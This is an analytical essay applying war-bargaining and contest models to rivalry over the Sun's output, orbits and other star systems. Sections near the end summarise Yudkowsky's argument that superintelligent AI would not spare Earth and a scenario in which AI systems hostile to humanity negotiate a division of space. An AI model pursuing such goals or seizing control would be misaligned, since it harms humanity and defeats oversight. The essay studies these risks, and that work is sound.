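Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share x where

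p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two sides can split $100 or fight over all of it at a cost of $20 each, with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Because the model measures the losses from war relative to the prize, a huge prize can make the range very narrow. If the prize were the Sun's whole output, a contestant that cared only about the total energy it controlled would hardly notice losing everything on Earth, so it would accept only slightly less than it expected to win by fighting. But most governments would consider the loss of their cities a disaster however much sunlight they won, so the range would stay wide.

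### How bargaining could still fail

Fearon considers three obstacles: private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems.

Private information can prevent a deal because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. If both players in the $100 example thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least $60, so no split would satisfy both. In a contest for sunlight, each side could count its rival's collectors with telescopes but could not see how good the rival's AI was at designing the next factory or breaking into a control system. If the rival proved that it had found a way in, the other side could fix the weakness.

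Rivals in Earth orbit can easily see each other's satellites, but it is harder to tell what the owners intend. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space*, China accused SpaceX in December 2021 of having twice flown Starlink satellites too close to its space station. China could not easily have told a careless manoeuvre from a deliberate test. On the Moon, one side might have a private survey showing that the crater beside a sunlit ridge is full of ice. Such a secret could spoil a negotiation but would hardly justify a war.

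Indivisible goods are a weaker explanation for fighting. Rivals can divide sunlight as finely as they like and split room in orbit by altitude. A single lunar ridge is harder to share, but Fearon points out that states can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to divide construction contracts. Two countries that wanted the same ridge could draw lots for it, and the winner could sell power to the loser.

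*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisibility never explains war by itself. If war would give one side an indivisible resource, such as a ridge, with probability p, a lottery with the same odds would give both sides the same chances without the destruction. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, which is a commitment problem.

Commitment problems are most serious for sunlight, because whoever gets more of it can build more machines and then demand a larger share. Powell compares such cases to the Golan Heights, where control of territory affected the next war. Gradual gains need not cause fighting, since the rising side can keep each demand just small enough that resisting isn't worthwhile, but a sudden jump in power is more dangerous. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, war becomes certain only if one concession raises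 the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Conceding a lunar ridge or a band of Earth orbits would hardly shift the odds that much, but conceding a position close to the Sun from which the owner could shade everyone else might do so.

### When growth is too fast for promises

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original prize. If B waits until A has a 90% chance of winning, A can expect 72% from a war and will not settle for less, so B can expect at most 28%. A would promise B 45% today to avoid a war, but nothing would make A keep the promise later, so B does better by attacking now.

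Powell shows that if both sides care enough about the future, B will attack whenever

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The table applies this to two actors with the same machinery, one of which starts copying it a year before the other. It assumes that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the machinery.

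| Doubling time | A's chance of winning after a year | Most B can count on if it waits and d = 20% | B attacks now if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 53% | 57% | 3% |
| One year | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Eight months | 74% | 41% | 19% |
| Six months | 80% | 36% | 23% |
| One month | 99.98% | 20% | 33% |

If war would destroy 20% of the contested resources, B prefers to attack once the doubling time falls below about seven and a half months. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time for automated industry on Earth is four to eight months, so the danger of an attack does not depend on the most extreme growth forecasts.

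Whether the sides fight also depends on how often they can renegotiate. With yearly doubling and talks every three months, A's chance of winning would rise by only about four percentage points between talks, and A could make concessions each time. With monthly doubling, it would rise by 39 points before the first talks.

War can wreck machines, but it leaves the asteroids and sunlight in place, so d could be very small for an actor that cares only about resources. But a country with a tenth of the machinery is far from beaten if it has a working nuclear deterrent, so as long as deterrence holds, A's early start in space changes the likely outcome of a war much less than the table assumes. A could also remove B's motive to fight by helping B start at the same time.

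Even when two countries would both gain from a deal, their leaders might not. Powell describes how a government may choose war because winning would improve its chances of staying in power. A government that feared losing control to the company running its solar collectors might choose a foreign war for the same reason.

### What certainty is worth to a cautious side

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China know that without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so they value each tenfold increase equally. If utility is log₁₀ of resources, winning is worth 4 and losing 0. A side with probability p of winning therefore has an expected utility of 4p, the same as it would get from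 a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

At even odds, the gamble is worth 100 units to each side. An equal split would give each side 5,000, or 50 times as much.

The side more likely to win accepts an equal split only if 10^(4p) is no more than 5,000, where p is its chance of winning. An equal split therefore suits both sides only when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, a deal has to be unequal. For example, a side with a 99% chance of winning would demand at least 91% of the resources.

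Forethought argues that both sides should want to settle early. At even odds of winning, 98% of the resources remain after each side gets the minimum it would accept. At 90% to 10%, only 60% remain. If two evenly matched sides expect to learn next year which of them has the 90% chance, waiting will shrink the gain from a deal whichever side that is. From any other starting odds, waiting for such news still shrinks the gain on average. A side that is ahead may still hold out, so the weaker side may have to offer it a larger share to settle now.

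The gain depends heavily on how the sides value resources. If each side values every extra unit equally (linear utility), the gamble at even odds is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 units, half a unit more than an equal split. If the race used up 1% of the winner's prize, an equal split would again be better for both sides, but only if each side's chance of winning was between 49.5% and 50.5%.

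If only one side has linear utility, the two can still make a deal, but that side can demand more than half while its rival would accept as little as 100 units. Each side therefore has a reason to look greedier than it is. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be rich and safe is probably closer to the logarithmic case, since a small fraction of the Sun's output would give them more energy than they could easily use. A movement or an AI system that wanted to fill as much space as possible with something it valued would be closer to the linear case.

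The gain also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept the 10 units each side starts with in Forethought's example, the gamble would be worth 316 units instead of 100, which is still far less than 5,000.

### What advanced AI would change

AI could make private information less of an obstacle to a deal. If both sides trusted the same forecasting methods, they would be less likely to both expect to win. Forethought suggests that AI could also check compliance without revealing either side's secrets, and that each side could give AI systems authority to enforce a deal even against the government that built them. These methods may not work, but even moderately reliable ones would make more deals possible.

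Better forecasts could also leave rivals with much less to gain from a deal, by replacing even odds with near certainty about who will win. Learning more about a rival doesn't always reduce the risk of war. Powell gives the example of Britain, which in 1939 grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance helps determine whether a particular dispute ends in fighting.

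Automated forces could reduce what an attacker loses by going to war. If robots did the fighting and each player's cost in Fearon's example fell from $20 to $5, the bargaining range would shrink from $30–70 to $45–55. Surprising a rival would also be easier. Forethought worries that one side could secretly build what it needed to break away from a deal. An AI system that could plan an attack in minutes would leave a human government little time to find out whether an alarm was false.

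AI probably helps most while industry is growing slowly enough for rivals to test their verification methods. If machinery were doubling every month, they would have to trust untested methods just when a mistake would do them the most harm.

### Attack and defence among solar collectors

Two swarms around the same star would always be within range of each other's weapons. A solid projectile moving at 50 km a second would take 35 days to cross the distance between Earth and the Sun, so the target would have plenty of time to move.

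A laser beam would cross the same distance in about eight minutes and arrive without warning. An infrared laser with a mirror one kilometre wide could focus on a spot about 370 metres across. At a trillion watts, it would heat that spot several thousand times as strongly as sunlight does at Earth. A swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's output with 20% efficient collectors would produce 76 billion times the laser's power.

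Distance gives collectors some protection from beam weapons. An attacker eight light-minutes away sees where the target was eight minutes ago, and the beam takes another eight minutes to arrive. In those sixteen minutes, a collector accelerating at a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity would move nearly 500 metres. At a tenth of the distance, it would move only about five metres before the beam arrived. Two swarms that kept well apart would be much safer from each other than two whose collectors shared the same orbits.

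Mines on Mercury and cities on Earth could not dodge an attack. If the owner of that swarm beamed 1% of its power at Earth, the planet would receive more than 4,000 times its normal sunlight. Swarm owners might therefore be fairly safe from one another, while people on Earth would have no defense against them.

An advantage to striking first can rule out peace even between equals. Powell calculates that no division is safe from attack if 2f(1 − d) > d, where f is how much attacking first raises a side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If d is 20%, raising the chance of winning from 50% to just over 62.5% would be enough. Destroying nine-tenths of a rival's collectors might well achieve that, and the rival would not catch up just by rebuilding at the same rate as the attacker. But the surviving tenth would still have enormous power to hit back.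 Dispersed collectors, each able to fire without orders from a central station, would deter a first strike much better than a few large power plants.

Deterrence could also take up so much of the rivals' output that war looked better. Powell cites President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose two equal swarm owners each spent 30% of their output on defence forever. Each would have 35% of the total output left. If they instead fought a war that destroyed 20% of the prize, each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, worth 40% on average, provided the winner could then disarm.

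### Whether expansion into space makes war more likely

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the use of space has already made the world more dangerous, because states can send long-range missiles through it. Deudney expects settlement of the solar system to increase the danger, because distant communities would grow apart and feel little sympathy for one another, and anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also aim one at it.

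The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* replies that asteroids make poor weapons. A large one might not pass close enough to a chosen target for centuries, the attacker would have to change its course years or decades ahead, and others would probably notice. Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide. The article also argues that abundant energy and materials would tend to make wars over resources obsolete, and that people living in fragile habitats would avoid provoking their neighbours.

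The reply is persuasive about asteroids but less so about abundance. When resources are plentiful, a side gives up less by granting its rival a generous share, but the rival could still use that share to become dangerous. The fragility of habitats may do little to restrain rivals whose industry is robotic, because few lives would be at risk. Asteroids are weak weapons, but a swarm's lasers could still threaten Earth.

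Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space warfare, finds Deudney's reasoning sound but too pessimistic about extinction. Satellites have made nuclear war less likely by checking compliance with treaties and warning of missile launches. Bowen adds that cooperation in space usually follows politics on Earth. The American–Soviet Apollo-Soyuz mission, for instance, resulted from better relations rather than causing them. If so, a joint space project is unlikely to reconcile rivals racing to automate industry.

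A review in The New Atlantis calls each of Deudney's arguments strong, but objects that together they would make almost any action look unacceptable. Bowen also notes that Deudney argues against human settlement, not economic development in space or robotic science. The warning that settlers would grow apart therefore does not easily apply to a contest between machines owned by governments on Earth, but the warning about bombardment does, because a collector that can beam power to a factory can also beam it at an enemy.

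### Building weapons to get a better treaty

States may build weapons for space that they never intend to use. Davies, Francois and Polanco (*The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, 2026) ask why governments subsidise research that could help their companies seize resources from others, even though international law makes the governments liable for the damage. An earlier version was titled *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space* (2024).

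One argument is that the threat of conflict affects the terms of the treaty that outlaws it. A government can push for a more favourable agreement by making its own firms more dangerous. Under assumptions the argument's proponents consider plausible, technologically advanced countries benefit, so today's subsidies are likely to entrench inequality between countries.

In Fearon's model, if two sides settle in the middle of the bargaining range, A receives p + (c_B − c_A)/2, where p is A's chance of winning a war and c_A and c_B are the losses each side would suffer from fighting. Weapons that raise A's chance of winning by ten percentage points therefore raise its share of the prize by the same amount, without any fighting. If both sides build equally good weapons, neither gets better terms and both have wasted the money. They may also have increased the advantage of striking first.

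This gives countries a reason to negotiate before they arm. It also means that a country building interceptors able to stop cargo rockets may want only to get its rivals to accept a smaller share. The rivals still have reason to worry, because the country will have the interceptors even if it fails to get the treaty it wants.

### Whether AI systems would spare Earth's sunlight

AI systems with their own goals might also take part in this bargaining. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about such systems, argues against some people's expectation that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Leaving a gap in a complete Dyson swarm so that sunlight could reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170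 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue that being able to afford a small gift doesn't give someone a reason to make it.

Some AI systems might want only a few gigawatts, which would leave plenty for Earth. But Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more driven systems, because those solve harder problems and earn more money. A single system that wanted all the sunlight would be enough to darken Earth.

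People could trade their work for Earth's sunlight only if they used the light to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. The principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee this. Under that principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed to supply both countries with hot dogs and buns from 26 to 25 hours in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the principle rests on the assumption that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many of them that work was worth less than their feed.

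People might be able to obstruct the AI, which would give them a stronger basis for a deal than their labour would. If the AI left a gap in its swarm to let sunlight reach Earth, it would lose as much energy over 1,000 years as it would by finishing the swarm 14 seconds late. Over five billion years, the loss would equal a delay of only 2.3 years. An AI that expected people to delay it for longer than that would do better to promise them their light. But the AI could close the gap once the swarm was complete and people could no longer threaten it, which makes this an extreme case of Powell's commitment problem.

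AI systems might also bargain with one another. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two systems with goals hostile to humanity estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They offer a deal to a third system that is loyal to the United States. Under its terms, humans keep control of Earth, the hostile systems get 50% and 25% of space, and the loyal system looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The three systems jointly build another AI to enforce the agreement.

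The loyal system accepts so little because it is risk-averse and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. With logarithmic utility, as in Forethought's example, a side with a 90% chance of winning would still demand about 40% of the resources, so the wish to avoid deaths would have to account for the rest of the concession. The hostile systems get a larger share because they care less about human lives, much as a side with linear utility gets more because it is less cautious.

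Earth survives in this scenario because a powerful party wants it to, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. He adds that an AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to spare them. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so keeping everyone alive would take around 800 billion watts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Competition among several AI systems improves the odds that at least one cares about people, but that one must also be strong enough that the others would rather make a deal than fight it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the scenario a little too fast and too optimistic, and suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out.

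## Comparing the solar-system contest with an interstellar race

Nearly all energy and matter lies outside the solar system. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and an interstellar race, a competition to reach and hold other star systems first, could decide who gets them. Such a race might start later than the solar-system contest and might be less intense, but neither implies the other, since rivals might barely compete even if they started early, and a late race could still ruin the resources at stake.

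Intensity here means the share of the prize that rivals spend on competing plus the chance that they use violence. If they spent half the prize and had a one-in-ten chance of fighting, the intensity would be 0.6. Spending counts only if rivals would not have made it anyway, so an interceptor counts but a solar collector that its owner needs for power does not. Adding the two parts treats the certainty of war as exactly as bad as spending the whole prize. That is arbitrary, so it helps to estimate the two parts separately.

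### Three chances to take control

Jordan Stone's essay describes three stages of competition in which one actor could take lasting control. The first is on Earth, where an actor could do so with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody succeeds, an actor could next try to dominate the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm and, later, star lifting. If several actors still share that energy, they then compete for the galaxy.

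Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will decide about 70% of who controls the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%. That leaves almost nothing for the galaxy, because Stone doubts that, if several actors had swarms, any one of them could reach most stars before the others. Even so, Stone is about 90% confident that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe.

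To show why the Sun matters more, Stone compares two actors who both want to control the galaxy from around 2040. One sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to build a swarm there. The other builds a swarm around the Sun first and uses its power to launch probes. Stone prefers the second plan. Without a swarm, the first actor has to rely on rockets, which could hardly make the trip in much less than 100 years, or on lasers on or near Earth. The second actor could block those lasers before the craft reached full speed, or later when the craft needed them to slow down, which would make it overshoot its target.

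Whether the rocket or the second actor's probe reaches Alpha Centauri first depends on how fast industry in space grows. The star system is about 4.3 light-years away. If industry doubled every year, the second actor would have a 0.1% swarm after about 37 years, and a probe launched then at half the speed of light would arrive nine years later, more than 50 years ahead of the rocket. If industry doubled every five years, building the same swarm would take 183 years, and the rocket would arrive first unless the second actor launched from a much smaller swarm.

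*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds a similar advantage in collecting nearby resources before a longer trip. In one example, a strong group leaves at once for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years if it also left at once, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from its surroundings. It wins if it gathers for at least seven years but no more than 40. This works only because the stronger group makes the mistake of not gathering resources first.

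### How soon probes could leave

The energy needed to launch interstellar probes might not delay the second contest for long. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long it would take to launch probes to every reachable galaxy using the Sun's entire output, assuming collectors were one-third efficient and launchers were half efficient. The probes would carry rockets only to slow down at their destinations. A swarm that collected 0.1% of the Sun's output would take 1,000 times as long to power the launches.

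| Probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Full swarm, 30-gram payload | 0.1% swarm, 30-gram payload | Full swarm, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 30 minutes | 21 days | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 6 hours | 250 days | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 2.3 hours | 96 days | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 24 minutes | 17 days | 754 years |

The mass of the payload matters more than the choice of rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram machine that lands on an asteroid and builds everything else from what it finds. They consider this plausible because an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, but nobody knows how to build such a machine. The 500-tonne version follows a cautious design from 1980, and with that payload a 0.1% swarm would need at least 750,000 years to launch all the probes. The two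 contests would therefore overlap at this scale only if very light payloads turned out to be possible.

A race to a few nearby stars would need far less energy. Launching one of the 35-tonne fission probes would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 20 months, allowing for losses in the launcher but no others. An economy that used a thousand times as much energy as today's could supply that in 14 hours.

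The launcher is harder to build. A magnetic gun that accelerated the probe at 1,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about 1.4 billion km long, more than nine times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams would not need a long barrel, but they would need other large equipment. Whoever first launches at such speeds will probably already have substantial industry in space.

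That actor may still prefer to wait. Sandberg points out that a delay of d years pays off if it allows a faster probe to make up the time, which happens when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is the distance in light-years and v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds as fractions of light speed. For Alpha Centauri, going from 10% to 20% of light speed saves more than 21 years, so a wait of up to that long would be worthwhile.

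*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives another reason to wait. In its model, colonists who want their descendants to stay at the front of the expansion should not leave in earnest until growth at home starts to slow. Industry that still doubles every year gains more by building at home than by sending part of itself away. A swarm that is 0.1% complete has about ten doublings left, so by this reasoning its owner should finish most of it before launching many probes.

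The solar-system contest will very likely come first, because companies are already filing for orbits, while an interstellar race needs launchers that only a large space industry could supply. The gap could shrink to a few years if industry doubled monthly and payloads weighed grams, or grow to centuries if industry doubled slowly and payloads weighed hundreds of tonnes. Forethought suggests that governments might divide other stars among themselves while negotiating the world order that will follow superintelligent AI, so bargaining over those stars could start well before either contest.

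### Who might skip the Sun

Waiting makes sense for an actor that expects to keep its share of the Sun, but less so for one that expects to lose everything. Sandberg shows that if two groups start at the same time and can see each other's actions, the richer one can send slightly faster probes to every destination and win them all. The poorer group may therefore do better by leaving early and in secret.

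A small head start would not keep the weaker group from being overtaken on a short trip. If it launched towards Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light and its rival noticed a year later, a probe sent immediately in pursuit at 80% of light speed would arrive more than two years before it. To arrive first, the weaker group would have to travel close to the practical speed limit or hide its destination.

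Others might leave because they care more about distant stars than about the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention people who want to spread happiness across the universe, space enthusiasts, religious groups, and criminals or oppressed minorities who want to escape. An AI system might leave more easily than people could, because it needs no life support.

A dominant group might respond by sending "police probes" ahead to stop anyone from escaping. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this could lead to a rush across the universe even if the dominant group had no use for the stars. Each side would consider its own launch a precaution, but the other would see it as an attack. Fear of being pre-empted is probably the most likely reason for an early interstellar race, since it could outweigh the benefits of waiting.

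### How much rivals would spend

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in 1980 for contests in which spending improves the odds but does not guarantee success. If two rivals spend x and y, the first wins with probability

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ),

where r measures how strongly effort decides the outcome. When r is 1, a rival that spends twice as much as the other wins two times out of three. When r is 2, it wins four times out of five, and when r is 0.2, spending twice as much raises its chance only from 50% to 53%.

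Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, set out the case of two equal rivals. Each keeps spending until one more unit would cost more than it added to expected winnings, which happens once each has spent r/4 of the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) states what each of n equal rivals gains, and subtracting those gains from the prize shows that together they spend

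r(n − 1)/n

of it. The formula holds until r reaches n/(n − 1), when they spend the whole prize. For larger values of r they would still spend no more than that on average.

| How strongly effort decides the outcome | Spent by two rivals | Spent by ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 10% | 18% |
| r = 1 | 50% | 90% |
| r = 2 | 100% | 100% |

People in experiments behave roughly like this. Baye and colleagues describe tests by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of players spent 56% of the prize when r was 1, slightly more than the formula's 50%, and 84% when r was 3.

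Suppose two equal rivals in the solar-system contest start together, double their machinery at the same rate and end up with matter in proportion to what they started with. A rival that began with twice as much machinery as the other would get two-thirds of the matter, so r is 1. If the prize is worth 100 units, each rival spends 25 to win an expected 50, and together they spend half the prize's value on competing. That estimate is probably too high, because much of the spending would go on machines that both sides wanted anyway. It would be too low if a slightly larger swarm let its owner destroy the other, since r would then be well above 1.

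For the interstellar race, suppose ten groups compete and their probes fly close to the practical speed limit. Dust and radiation make it dangerous to go much faster, so extra spending hardly improves any group's chances. If r is 0.2, the ten groups together spend resources worth 18% of the prize. If their probes are still well below the limit, a little more energy could win every destination, so r would be very high and the groups would be willing to spend as much as the whole prize is worth.

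Competitors in an interstellar race could not waste a large share of the galaxy at the first launch, because they would have only the solar system to use up, and it is about one part in 250 billion of the Milky Way. The race could waste a large share only if colonies along the way also used up most of what they found.

### How colonists could burn up the galaxy

In Hanson's model of interstellar colonization, colonists land at "oases", such as star systems, grow there and send out new probes. Nobody enforces claims to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Colonies have different goals and make their own decisions. After many generations, the colonies at the front of the expansion are those that advanced fastest, whatever else their founders cared about.

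Ignoring the time that a probe needs to slow down, colonists' average speed is

w = x / (s + x/v),

where x is the distance between stops, s is the time spent at each stop and v is the speed in flight. With stops every ten light-years and flights at half the speed of light, colonists who stay 100 years at each stop advance at 8% of light speed. Those who stay only 20 years advance at 25% and take the oases ahead.

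Expanding faster takes more resources. As long as more than one of a colony's probes survives to found another colony, its descendants can pull ahead by leaving sooner or flying farther, even if they lose more probes. Hanson finds that this continues until, on average, only one of a colony's probes survives. Nearly everything a frontier colony builds then goes into replacing losses.

Tougher probes are very valuable under these conditions. If the danger per light-year is constant and only one probe in a trillion survives, halving the danger raises the survival rate to one in a million. Hanson concludes that a million probes twice as hard to destroy are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, so colonists would invest heavily in protection as well as numbers.

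Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would first use the material that supports fast growth, and in their hurry they might leave a star's mass or most of its light unused. So even in this model the race need not waste everything, and slower colonists might later use what the first wave left.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that colonists need not travel in short hops. If probes can cross most of the distance in one flight, every colony is only one or two steps from home, so selection has little opportunity to change what colonists want. Sandberg also doubts that expansion would waste a large share of resources, because even very fast probes need little energy compared with the resources they could reach. The exception is a race at the speed limit in which each group launches huge numbers of probes, each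 with a small chance of success.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear", partly because nobody knows how quickly colonists could use most of a star's energy for launches. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinated strongly before leaving, selection for speed would be much weaker.

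Only part of Hanson's argument applies inside one solar system. The first to reach a good asteroid may well keep it, machines could copy themselves through dozens of generations, and when nobody enforces claims, contestants have reason to grab fast-growing resources before others do. But the machines' owners could inspect the copies and correct any that changed. With only two or three contestants, there would also be few strategies for selection to act on. Signals take minutes rather than years, so rivals could respond to a violation.

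### Attack and defence between stars

Stone expects defence to have the advantage between stars once both sides have a Dyson swarm. If the swarms are equally large, Stone estimates that a defender could hold off the attacker's whole swarm with a fifth of its own, and perhaps with a twentieth. Dust spread around the defender's system would absorb the first shots and provide some warning. The defender could also repair damage with nearby material, while the attacker would have to send everything across light-years. An attacker 100 light-years away would have to wait a century after a strike to see whether it had worked, and would then still have to occupy the system.

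A rough calculation supports this. Collectors would have more than eight years to dodge a beam fired from Alpha Centauri's distance, compared with minutes within the solar system. Those with small thrusters could be almost anywhere in their orbits by then, so the attacker would have to light up the whole swarm. If it turned 20% of a Sun-like star's output into a beam as wide as Mercury's orbit, the beam would add about 7,000 watts per square metre. Collectors at that distance from the star already receive more than this from sunlight, so many would probably survive. Planets would be much easier to hit because their positions are predictable.

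Sandberg gives a different reason for assuming that claimed resources are safe. A defender that was about to lose could destroy the resources, so the invader would use up some of its own in the attack and gain none. This would deter an invader that wanted the resources, but not one that wanted to eliminate the defender.

New colonies would be much less secure than old ones. Stone expects fighting to favour the attacker for perhaps the first 20 years after settlers arrive, before they have built a simple swarm. A 500-tonne machine would need about 53 doublings to grow to a twentieth of a full swarm. That would take 53 years if it doubled every year, or four and a half if it doubled every month. In the slower case, settlers who arrived ten years ahead could still lose the star to the next arrivals. The defender's advantage at old colonies would keep them peaceful but give rivals more reason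 to rush for empty stars.

### Which contest would be fiercer

Violence seems more likely in a contest around the Sun than in an interstellar race. Rivals in the solar system could strike each other within minutes, and each could take light that the other was using, whereas settling one star takes nothing from the people at the next. Solar-system rivals could also watch each other grow, and a side that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might attack while it still could, because the stronger side could not credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later (the commitment problem). Quick retaliation would deter some attacks, but it would also leave little time to correct a false alarm.

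Winning the solar-system contest would matter even more if the winner could stop others from leaving. An actor that dominated the Sun could block rivals' launch lasers or shoot at their probes as they left. If winning raised its chance of controlling the Milky Way by one in a million, that would be worth 250,000 stars to someone who valued every star equally. Most governments probably would not value distant stars that way, but a movement or an AI system whose goal was to fill the galaxy might.

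The solar-system contest might be milder than an interstellar race because the Sun is only one star, and rivals might spend a smaller share of a smaller prize. This holds only under some models, and not if winning the Sun also brought the galaxy. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in Tullock's model the share stays the same whatever the prize is worth, as long as each unit of effort costs the same. In the paper's own model of large contests, where random noise affects who wins and costs rise with the square of effort, doubling the prize doubles the share.

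Monitoring and repeated dealings are better reasons to expect restraint. A message takes about 17 minutes to travel the distance from Earth to the Sun and back, compared with 8.6 years for Alpha Centauri. In Forethought's example, someone on Earth keeps their side of a deal with someone in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before finding out that the other party cheated. Rivals around the Sun could stop cooperating almost as soon as the other side cheated, then start again if it did. They could also adjust their division of the sunlight as circumstances changed.

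Repeating a contest reduces waste only if rivals use the repetition to make deals. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that rivals fighting a series of battles for one prize always spend less, on average, than the prize is worth. But the upper limit on their spending approaches the prize's full value as the minimum number of battles needed to settle the contest grows. A long series of unregulated races for asteroids could therefore be very wasteful.

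The solar-system contest is probably more intense if its winner can control departures to other stars and industry grows too fast for rivals to renegotiate. The interstellar race could be more intense if it lasted for many generations without rules, because colonies could spend most of what they found even with little fighting. For example, if rivals around the Sun spent 25% of the prize and had a 20% chance of violence, a peaceful race between stars would have to waste 45% of its prize to be equally intense. That much waste is unlikely if ships make long direct flights, but more plausible if independent colonies expand in short hops.

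The solar-system contest may also determine what kind of interstellar race follows. Punishment from a distant star would arrive too late, so Forethought proposes that every probe carry an AI system strong enough to stop colonists from seizing other people's stars or racing wastefully. Anyone who wanted such a rule would have to impose it before the probes left, perhaps with a moratorium on interstellar travel. A single group that left first could settle stars under its own rules.

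## Choosing a rule for dividing the resources

Contestants who would rather divide the solar system than fight over it still have to choose a rule. They could give shares to people or to countries, sell them, charge rent, limit what anyone may hold, or put most of the resources off limits. Almost any rule that gives ordinary people something would make them very rich, so the rules differ mainly in who ends up with power.

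### Equal shares for everyone alive

Dividing the Sun's output equally among about 8.2 billion people would give each person some 4.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, over 2,400 times the power humanity uses now. Even if collectors caught only 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a fifth of that into electricity, each person would get about half as much power as the whole world uses today. An equal share of the asteroid belt would be about 290 million tonnes.

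One policy Forethought lists as tentatively promising is to distribute the solar system's resources evenly, with portions reserved for future generations. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, suggested gradually distributing tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. They reasoned that human skills may lose nearly all their economic value after AGI while capital earns extraordinary returns, so everyone will need some capital. Providing that capital from space would disrupt little, because nobody would have to give up anything they already own.

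If a tenth of the sunlight were distributed now and the rest kept for later, each person would get about 245 times the energy that all of humanity uses today. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a person in later rounds. If people can one day copy their minds into computers, someone could make a million copies and claim a million shares. Giving all the copies a single share between them would prevent that, but someone could still create many loyal descendants to claim more shares. The rule could instead reserve a fixed amount for each family line, but people born into large families would then get less.

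Powerful countries might refuse to give every person an equal share, since Americans are only about 4% of the world's people and the Chinese about 17%. But in Forethought's example, a cautious power with even odds of winning a race for all 10,000 units would accept just 100 units instead of racing. Equal shares would give Americans about 410 units and the Chinese about 1,700. If each government valued its citizens' shares as its own, both would prefer equal shares to a race as long as the American chance of winning was between about 19% and 65%. However, they would do even better by splitting everything between themselves.

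### Shares that people can sell

The most detailed plan for equal shares accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. The proposals for space are in an epilogue and a supplement because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

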